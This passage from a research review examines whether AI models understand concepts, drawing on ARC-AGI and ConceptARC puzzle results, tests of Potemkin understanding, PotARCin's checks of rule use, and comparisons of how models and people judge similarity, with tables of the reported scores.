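Harnesses also had large effects in earlier results. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The Foundation concluded that a hand-built harness mostly reflects the intelligence of the people who built it. That explanation fits GPT-6 Astra's score less well, because the score is an average over games that the Foundation keeps private.

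GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% means it learned almost every game in about as few actions as the human baseline. That is impressive by Chollet's measure of efficiency, at least if the model's developers didn't train it on similar games. But an action count doesn't show which concepts the player used, and no one appears to have published an analysis of the rules GPT-6 Astra inferred. The available evidence about concepts comes from older models and simpler puzzles.

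### How systems came to solve the puzzles

The first successful programs only combined concepts that their programmers had supplied. The programmers wrote a library of basic operations, such as finding the objects in a grid, picking the largest one or filling an enclosed area. The program then searched for a combination of operations that reproduced all the examples. This method won the 2020 competition and dominated for the next three years.

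Test-time training produced the jump to 53.5% in 2024. This method adjusts a trained network's parameters again for each new puzzle before the network answers it, using the puzzle's own examples and altered copies of them, such as copies with the colours swapped. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition by combining this method with large numbers of artificial puzzles.

Long reasoning brought the largest gains. A reasoning model can write down a possible rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. On the simpler ConceptARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues found that o3 got 77.1% right, while GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, got 14.6%. The Foundation regards reasoning models as the first language models with some ability to adapt to new problems, but says they reason well only in fields that they know a lot about and that let a computer check answers during training.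 Grid puzzles can easily become such a field, because a computer can check every answer.

In a new form of program search, an AI agent infers a program for an unfamiliar game. *Schema* (2026) applies this method to the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

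### Can practice buy a high score?

The Foundation believes that developers have, deliberately or not, trained their models on so much ARC-like material that scores on the first two versions are inflated. According to its paper, a developer could ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, train the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles would be new in kind to the model, even if it had never seen any of them. A high score would then reflect the extra training, which Chollet calls "buying" skill.

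The Foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but in its reasoning the model described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. The model had clearly met ARC material before and recognised the format. But the colour code is public, so knowing it isn't evidence that the model had practised on millions of puzzles. Some practice is also legitimate, since *ARC Prize 2024* says the public training puzzles exist to expose solvers to the core knowledge they need. The dispute is about how much practice a solver can have before its score stops measuring what Chollet wanted to measure.

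In a more direct test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, such as `!` for 0 and `@` for 3, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public puzzles in both forms. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The rules were the same, so some of the model's success depended on the usual digits. But it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably never practised on, which memory of the format can't easily explain. The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers only one model.

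### The rules behind the right answers

To compare the rules that models state with the grids they produce, Beger and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all 480 test items in ConceptARC. They presented the items either as tables of digits or as images, with or without access to Python. The human results came from the original ConceptARC study, whose participants saw images. The table shows the percentage of grids that were correct on the first attempt, with models set to medium reasoning effort.

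| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73 | not tested |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 did slightly better than people. Formatting explains some of Claude's shortfall, since its score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format are counted. When the puzzles were given as images, all three models did much worse, often getting even the size of the grid wrong. Python helped o3 here because it could use image-processing software to read the picture.

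The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and incorrect rules that didn't. Four team members who independently classified a sample of 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time. The next table shows the kinds of rules stated for the correct grids. The models worked from text with Python, and people worked from images.

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not classify |
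|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Judged by accuracy alone, o3 would have looked at least as good as people at finding the intended abstractions.

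The human figure is uncertain because many participants wrote nothing usable. Leaving out the rules that the researchers couldn't classify raises the figure from 7% to 9%. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, and there would be no difference from o3. That is unlikely, since people often write vague descriptions of things they understand. The ConceptARC study also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

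A bigger problem is that people saw pictures while the models saw digits. A red square stands out as an object in a picture, but in a table of digits it is a scatter of 2s, which a model may try to do arithmetic on. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often, but some of this difference may come from the format. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing others' claim that a high score on these same tables of digits shows humanlike abstraction. Their results do count against that claim, but they are weaker evidence that models and people would still differ if both saw the same thing.

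On images, by contrast, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the items but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models sometimes recognised the abstraction in a picture but couldn't read or redraw the grid accurately enough to apply it.

All three models date from 2025, and the researchers didn't try the highest reasoning settings, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

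### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Gemini's rule of sorting the shapes by size and colour number fit every example it saw. The objection to such rules is that they generalise differently from the intended ones, which can be checked against the published percentages. Working with text and Python, o3 produced a correct grid about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude.

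Some of this gap may arise because models resort to strange rules on harder puzzles. The comparison also isn't neutral, since the designer's rule determines which grid counts as correct. But that rule is a fair standard for judging whether models generalise as people do, because at least one person stated it for 476 of the 480 items.

Some unintended rules are plainly shortcuts. In one puzzle, several shapes overlap, and the solver has to find the one at the bottom of the stack. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Shapes at the bottom tend to be partly covered, so this rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all of that puzzle's test grids. It would fail if a solid shape lay under a sparse one.

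Other cases are harder to judge. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this rule as unintended because it depends on neighbouring cells rather than objects. Yet it is close to how a mathematician might define "outside", as whatever one can reach from the edge without crossing the boundary. Applied once to a solid magenta block, however, the rule would remove the rim and leave the centre, whereas someone who saw the block as one object would presumably remove all of it. Rules like this seem to contain part of the human concept, and classing them as either intended or unintended leaves that out.

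The models can usually produce the intended rule, but they don't choose it as reliably as people do. Over all its runs on text, o3 stated the rule at least once for 412 of the 480 items, and the three models together did so for 454. ARC assumes that a simple rule about objects is better than a complicated one about numbers. This assumption seems to come naturally to people looking at a picture, but much less so to models given digits.

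### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it, and with three test grids per puzzle, a model could solve a puzzle by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems with a program that generates new puzzles, each built from a layout, a selector and an action. The layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around it, the selector might pick out the objects inside the rectangle, and the action might turn them green. Changing the selector to "above" gives a puzzle about a different concept. The researchers used the program to build ConceptARC-100, with 100 puzzles for each of the 16 original concepts. They checked all 1,600 by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids.

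The researchers tested only models with publicly available parameters. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It did well on finding the centre (83%) and on above and below (73%), but poorly on putting objects in order (40%), telling same from different (36%) and counting (33%). It solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

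The 23% is hard to interpret. A solver that always knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten grids right in only 35% of the puzzles. The model also received each test grid in a separate session, so it had to infer the rule ten times, whereas a person would infer it once and keep it. Mondorf and colleagues report no human scores on the new puzzles either. Still, the result shows that solving one grid is weak evidence of having a rule that works in general. It is unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from finding different rules and how much from errors in applying them. Researchers have begun to study this separately with a test called PotARCin, which checks whether models can use the rules they state.

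The same models did much better on the original ConceptARC, where Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.7%. The researchers judged the new puzzles to be no harder, so they suspect that some models had seen the old ones. Another possibility is that the new grids are harder for models to process, since every model did worse on them, including weak ones that had never done well on the old puzzles. For counting, the researchers also point to a difference in design. The old puzzles usually show the count as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it over the original picture.

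One of their experiments illustrates Chollet's point that more training data can raise a system's skill. They trained VARC, a small network with 18 million parameters, from scratch on only the examples in the new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right and fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4% right and fully solved 58.3%. The extra examples put it well ahead of every reasoning model in the study, including models more than a thousand times its size.

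### Do the models group puzzles by concept?

Mondorf and colleagues also studied how the models represent puzzles internally. Each layer of a network turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers when a model finished reading the third example, and used them to measure how similarly the model represented different puzzles. They then compared a puzzle with two others, one that shared its label and one that didn't, and checked whether it was closer to the one that shared its label. If the label made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time.

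In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the grouping was strongest, it happened 73.4% of the time for puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. It happened 64.5% of the time for puzzles with the same concept, such as "inside and outside", 62.5% for those with the same layout and 57.7% for those with the same selector. Puzzles that involved moving objects tended to lie close together even when they had different concepts and quite different rules. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

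The researchers conclude that the models form stable abstractions of operations, which generalise across varied puzzles. Puzzles with the same action might simply look alike, so the researchers compared only puzzles with the same kind of layout and similar colours, grid sizes and numbers of changed cells. The figure for actions fell only slightly, from 73.4% to 71.6%, while a comparison based on visual features alone reached about 60%. The models therefore seem to represent something that many different scenes have in common, and "recolour" is a real abstraction in that sense.

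"Stable" seems too strong, though, because at 73.4%, more than a quarter of the comparisons come out wrong. The result is also only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, since they didn't show that the models use these groupings to solve the puzzles. And a model that represents "recolour" still has to work out which objects to recolour. In a puzzle about containment, that step uses the concept "inside", and the selector was the property that showed up most weakly.

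These results don't show that the models lack the concepts. The figure for concepts is well above chance, and in VARC, puzzles about expanding objects formed a cluster that split further into those about objects inside a region and those about objects outside it. A concept label also covers many different actions, so puzzles that share a concept should be less alike than puzzles that share an action. People might group the puzzles by action too, but nobody seems to have tested this. The researchers also took their measurements before the models began to reason in writing, so they would miss a concept such as containment if a model identified it only while writing. Mondorf and colleagues suggest altering the representations directly, for instance by pushing one towards the "recolour" cluster, to see whether the model's answer changes to match.

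## Can a system that states a rule correctly also use it?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem to complete, in which the first line ended in "out" and the third was missing its last word. GPT-4o chose "soft", yet when asked, it seemed to recognise that the two words don't rhyme.

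The researchers call such cases potemkins, after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. The model states the right rule and then fails to follow it, whereas in the grid puzzles, models often got the right answer from a rule the designer hadn't intended.

### Why a short exam works for people

An exam in game theory contains only a few of the possible questions, but a student who does well usually understands the subject. Mancoridis and colleagues think exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which leads to consistent mistakes. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will give the wrong definition and write every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the error.

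To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ for which

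$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

So anyone who gets the keystone right has understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

and each string that it then gets wrong is a potemkin. This is impossible for people by definition, but it is possible for models if they can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. In that case a model could pass an exam that no student with an equally poor grasp of the subject would pass.

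Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) give an example of such an unhuman mistake in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They asked several leading models to write a web application for practising chess endgames that can be won in one move. The models could write code for a working board, but they usually supplied impossible positions, such as one where it was White's turn and Black was already in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would verify the endgames. Mineault and colleagues blame a failure to monitor one's own work, which is different from lacking the concept of check.

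The formal definition doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstanding. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one line has departed from $f^*$ and would count as misunderstanding haiku. A potemkin rate is therefore a rate of wrong answers, and showing that they come from misunderstanding requires further evidence.

### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. As the keystone question, they asked each model to define the concept, and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task: judging whether an example was an instance of the concept, producing an instance that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it became or stopped being an instance.

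The reported potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is doubled so that a model that guesses would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models got 40% of those answers wrong.

These averages combine fields with very different failure rates. When the models had to write a scenario showing two psychological biases but not a third, Claude 3.5 never failed and no model failed more than 27% of the time. When they had to construct an example in game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time. About four-fifths of the editing answers came from game theory, so the overall failure rate for editing mostly reflects that field.

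Some of the game-theory tasks were hard even for someone who understood the concept. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. A student who knew exactly what "Pareto-optimal" means could still get this wrong at the first attempt. The bias-classification task has a different weakness. Its examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and an answer counted as correct if it matched that of at least two of three psychologists, so a model's "wrong" answer may only reflect a different judgment about the writer.

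*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the idea of the keystone. It points out that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much, and that the study did not measure a human error rate. The writer still regards the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would do better.

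Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before it counted as having passed the keystone, and its later answers improved only modestly. Their only evidence on whether people would fail the same tasks is a selection of mistakes that they say a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. They seem right about "out" and "soft", but that doesn't establish how people would do on the payoff tables.

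### Do models agree with themselves?

A model might have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of a concept, or it might have no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate session, they asked each model whether its own example was an instance of the concept.

GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5's about 30%, where random answers would give 50%. The rates were much lower for the reasoning models, at less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Such contradictions may explain GPT-4o's failures, but they are a poor explanation of DeepSeek-R1's, which must come from consistent misunderstandings, harder tasks or disputable grading.

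The researchers also devised an automatic test that works for any subject. After a model answers an exam question correctly, it writes related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. It also grades altered answers to which it has deliberately added an error. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also wrongly approve its own mistakes. But that assumes every wrong grade reveals a misunderstanding, and some could come from a slip in calculation or from an altered answer that was still correct.

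Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports a similar, earlier finding. In a study presented in 2024, GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about text and images that AI had generated. Nouha Dziri, who co-wrote the study, called this "a paradox compared to how humans actually operate".

### Five uses of one grid rule

Definitions of a haiku are all over the web, so a model can repeat one without having worked anything out. The rule of a grid puzzle is a better test in this respect, because the solver has to infer it from examples. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the Potemkin tests to the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, a model has to do five things besides solving it in the usual way:

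- **Definition:** write a Python program that carries out the rule. The program has to work on the original examples and on about 300 new ones.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule. All five judgments must be right.
- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing it too much.
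- **Inversion:** start from an output grid and find an input that would produce it.

Each task takes place in a new session. A program that implements the intended rule scores each answer, so the results don't depend on human graders. The table gives the average of two runs on the public puzzles.

| | Correct grid | Correct program | All five uses | All five, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
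| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The three proprietary models, at the top, score almost the same on the usual test, but the rates at which they pass all five uses differ by about 20 points. Kimi has the lowest score on the usual test, yet it passes all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude.

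A model passes all five uses on a puzzle only if its program was right, so dividing the third column by the second shows how often a model that stated the rule correctly could also use it in the other four ways. This share is 73% for Gemini, 63% for GPT-5.4, 60% for Kimi, 56% for Claude and 36% for MiniMax.

The models had probably trained on these puzzles, so Beger and colleagues also made 50 new ones, called P-ARC. On these, the models produced 17% to 64% of the grids correctly but passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. Much of this drop came from failures to state the rule, since the models wrote a correct program only 6% to 25% of the time. Across all five models and both runs, they wrote 67 correct programs, and in 21 of those cases they also passed the other four tests.

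### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Anyone who has to pass five tests will do worse than someone who has to pass one, even if the tests are equally easy. Beger and colleagues therefore calculated how often each model would pass all five if its failures were independent, by multiplying its five separate scores. For GPT-5.4, this gives

$$0.736 \times 0.838 \times 0.772 \times 0.840 \times 0.851 \approx 0.34$$

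Its actual score was 46.6%. Every model beat its own baseline, by 7 to 19 points, because some puzzles are easier than others and a model that passes one test on an easy puzzle tends to pass the other tests on that puzzle.

GPT-5.4 scored 73.6% on writing a program, the hardest of the five uses for it. If its failures had all fallen on the same puzzles, it would also have passed all five uses on 73.6% of puzzles. Its actual score on all five was 38 points below its grid score. About 11 of those points arise because writing a program was harder for it than producing a grid, and the other 27 because it failed different uses on different puzzles.

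Unrelated mistakes would produce a similar drop. GPT-5.4 passed the usual test 84% of the time. If a solver passed each of the five tests at that rate and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all five on only 42% of the puzzles. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than that, so its drop is weak evidence of any failing beyond what its usual score already shows. The same calculation for Claude gives 52%, well above its actual 38%, so Claude does seem to have had trouble with some of the uses, mainly writing programs and classifying pairs.

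Many of the failures do look like slips. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. Beger and colleagues also retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given five different tests, and 20.2% of the time when given the same kind of test five times. Repeating one kind of test would therefore have produced most of the failures found with five different ones. Without the generation test, the two rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. However, choosing only puzzles the model had already passed leaves out those where it reliably passes one kind of test and fails another, which are the cases that matter most here.

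### When the program is right and the answer is wrong

Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's answers matched the output of its own programs. They kept only programs that solved the puzzle's original examples and test grids. On other tests, the programs' output matched 99.1% of the models' correct answers but only 21.1% of their wrong ones. The researchers call this direct evidence of a failure like potemkin understanding.

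The 21.1% figure is weak evidence of how often models contradict themselves. A wrong answer can match the program's output only when the program has made the same mistake. If every program had been correct, the figure would have been 0%, even for a model that made one mistake in a thousand. The 21.1% are therefore the mistakes in which the model consistently followed an unintended rule.

A more useful measure is how often a model answers wrongly when its program is right. Beger and colleagues' published counts give these error rates, pooled over the five models.

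| | Public puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a single pair | 7% | 19% |
| Making up a new pair | 16% | 40% |
| Finding an input for a given output | 10% | 30% |

On the public puzzles, a model that has written a correct program usually uses the rule correctly. The 16% error rate for making up a pair is still surprising, since the model can choose an easy grid. The error rates on new puzzles are much higher but harder to interpret. Only about half of the programs that solved a new puzzle's original examples also passed the wider set of tests, so in many of these cases the model hadn't found the rule.

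Also, the program and the other answers come from separate sessions, so a model that makes up a bad pair may have inferred a different rule that time rather than failed to follow the one it had written down. A more informative test would show a model its own program and then ask for a new pair. If the model still failed, as GPT-4o failed to follow its own account of ABAB, the problem would clearly be in using the rule.

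### Are the tests fair to the models?

Neither study measured how well people would do. For P-ARC, two or three team members usually tried each new puzzle, and the researchers kept it if at least one member produced the right grid, but nobody attempted the five other uses under test conditions. If people passed each of the five 90% of the time and their errors were independent, they would pass all five only 59% of the time, about the same as Gemini on the public puzzles.

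People sometimes make mistakes when applying a concept they have apparently grasped. In one ConceptARC puzzle, described by Moskvichev and colleagues, a person correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but deleted the original. In another, a person correctly extended a line to the edge of the grid but turned the object it came from into a solid block. PotARCin used real human errors of this kind as some of the wrong pairs in its classification test, and on the new puzzles the models accepted between 47% and 71% of these pairs as correct. People may also find such near-misses hard to spot.

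Beger and colleagues mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money, and higher effort might well raise the scores. When they turned off Claude's reasoning altogether, its score on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, and the share of puzzles for which it wrote a correct program fell from 67% to 48%. They ran the usual grid test at the same low effort, so the comparison between the two tests is fair at that setting.

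Psychologists who study children have long known that a child can fail a task despite having the ability it tests, because the task also requires something else, such as remembering instructions or holding back a response. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in language models. In one test, which used the digit matrices from the work on analogy, they either had the model write the answer or compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed list of options. The second method is less demanding because the right answer only has to be more probable than the listed alternatives. The models did better with the less demanding method on this and three other kinds of task, and the difference was largest for models that were small or had less training.

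Such demands probably explain part of the Potemkin results. In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 misjudged only 9% of ready-made examples but got 63% wrong when it had to construct one to meet a request. It is unlikely that it had the concepts for the first task but lacked them for the second. But extra demands don't explain mistakes in classification as well, because classification requires only a yes or no. They should also matter less for the largest models, if Hu and Frank's pattern continues.

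In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue more broadly that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but take its failures at face value. In one comparison they describe, people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that one process inside a network can interfere with another. Small networks trained on arithmetic can contain a general method for adding numbers and still give wrong answers because memorised sums interfere with it. Similar interference could explain why a model states a rule correctly and then breaks it.

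They also criticize the assumption that a model lacks an ability unless it works the way people do. A network with its own general method of addition can add, they argue, however strange the method. This objection hardly applies to the haiku test, since a model that accepts a poem with the wrong number of syllables isn't using a different but equally good concept of haiku. It applies better to PotARCin, which marks answers wrong if they follow an unintended rule. The roughly one-fifth of mistakes that match the model's own program may be answers of this kind.

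Like Mancoridis and colleagues, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question whether researchers should test models on exams written for people. Mancoridis and colleagues worry that such exams overstate what models can do, while Millière and Rathkopf worry that human standards understate it. Both can happen, depending on whether a model can pass the exam from memory.

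### The same gap in scientific problems

Work on newer models suggests that the gap between stating a rule and using it persists outside poems and grids. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) evaluates Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems set in worlds with invented laws of physics. In a typical error, a model named the invented law of decay correctly but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. Like the jumbled alphabets, these problems require the solver to use a new convention instead of a familiar one.

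In calculations for environmental science, models sometimes correctly described a quantity as an average over a layer, then used it as if it were a flow through the surface. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) includes trap problems, which are ordinary problems changed so that the standard method no longer applies. Models that had solved the ordinary version still failed the trap version between 3% and 36% of the time across nine set-ups, and weaker models failed more often. Turning on reasoning narrowed this gap for every model but didn't close it, and the models still didn't check whether the standard method applied.

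## Do AI systems group and relate things as people do?

Psychologists also study concepts with questions that have no right answer. They ask which of three objects is the odd one out, how strongly people associate a word with smell, or whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Thousands of these answers show how a person's concepts relate to one another. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and compare its pattern of answers with people's.

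### From odd ones out to a map

*Centaur* (2024) gives the example of a real trial in which a participant was shown a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, and chose the pug as the odd one out. This means that the ladle and the bottle seemed more alike to that person than either did to the pug, but it doesn't show why. The person may have been thinking of kitchens, or of things that aren't alive, and only further choices can show which.

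Which two objects people pair also depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the method described here, points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead.

To turn such choices into a map, researchers give each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, one for each dimension and none of them negative. The similarity of two objects, $x_i \cdot x_j$, comes from multiplying their numbers on each dimension and adding up the results. The more similar $i$ and $j$ are, the more likely it is that $k$ is the odd one out:

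$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose a map has two dimensions, food and drink, with the tomato at (1, 0), milk and wine at (1, 1), and the table at (0, 0). Among tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the table is the odd one out with a probability of 58%. The same coordinates also account for the choice of the tomato when wine replaces the table. Milk and wine then have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 1, so the tomato is the odd one out, again with a probability of 58%.

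A program finds the dimensions from people's choices. It starts with random numbers for each object and adjusts them to make the observed choices more probable, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. The standard collection has 1,854 objects, which can form 1.06 billion triplets. The human data cover only 4.7 million choices, but that is enough because each object has the same numbers in every triplet it appears in. The resulting human map has 66 dimensions.

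### Two models' maps of everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the same 4.7 million questions to two models. GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a short definition, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as the human participants had. The researchers built a map for each model and chose 66 dimensions to match the human map.

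| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the map predicts | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible prediction | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects the map places in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Dimensions that resemble a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The first two rows show how well each map predicts the choices of the system it came from, so they don't measure agreement with people. No map can predict the choices perfectly, because answers to the same question vary. The human answers vary mostly between individuals, while the models' answers vary across repeats, since Du and colleagues asked each model the same question 14 to 25 times. GPT-3.5 was about as inconsistent with itself as different people are with one another.

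The third row is more impressive. The researchers tested whether an object's position on the map was enough to tell which of 18 categories, such as animals or vehicles, it belonged to. Chance accuracy would be about 10%. Neither model had to sort anything into categories, but their odd-one-out choices contained nearly as much information about categories as people's did.

The last row depends on a lenient standard. A dimension counts as resembling a human one if their correlation is above 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. At 0.4, one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Du and colleagues also report that all three maps share 38 dimensions, but they required a correlation of only 0.2 for that count.

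Only the human map had dimensions for red, white and black, and for some shapes, such as tubes. GPT-3.5's map divided things into finer categories, separating livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks. GPT-3.5 presumably had the information that fire engines are red, but it rarely used colour to judge similarity. This is partly because the definitions contained little about colour, and descriptions based on the actual pictures brought its choices closer to people's. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini was shown the colours and its map had no dimension for red or black either.

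Du and colleagues also compared the maps with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Gemini's map matched activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places almost as well as the human map did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any map that separated people and animals from places would probably match those areas to some extent.

A single task may also give a misleading picture of a model. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) describes a model asked to pick the odd one out when one object had a unique colour and another a unique shape. Its preferences were fairly stable in sets of four or more objects, but with exactly three it leaned more towards shape, and the researchers could find no reason for the change. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares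 several ways of measuring similarity. Distances based on a model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's ratings of pairs, but those based on its odd-one-out choices accounted for only 69%. Similarity measures based on people's answers were more consistent across tasks. As with the rules in the grid puzzles, the models' answers depended partly on which use of the concept the researchers tested.

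### Smelling a flower, kicking a ball

Researchers can also ask about one feature of a word at a time instead of comparing objects. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two collections of human ratings that cover about 4,442 English words and 18 features in total. Seven features don't refer directly to the senses or to movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six are sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concern movement, such as how much people experience something with their legs or hands.

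The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. For each feature, they tested whether a model's ratings differed more from a person's than two people's ratings differ from each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence of a larger difference.

| | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
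| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On pleasantness, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings. On the hands and arms, the correlation was 0.66.

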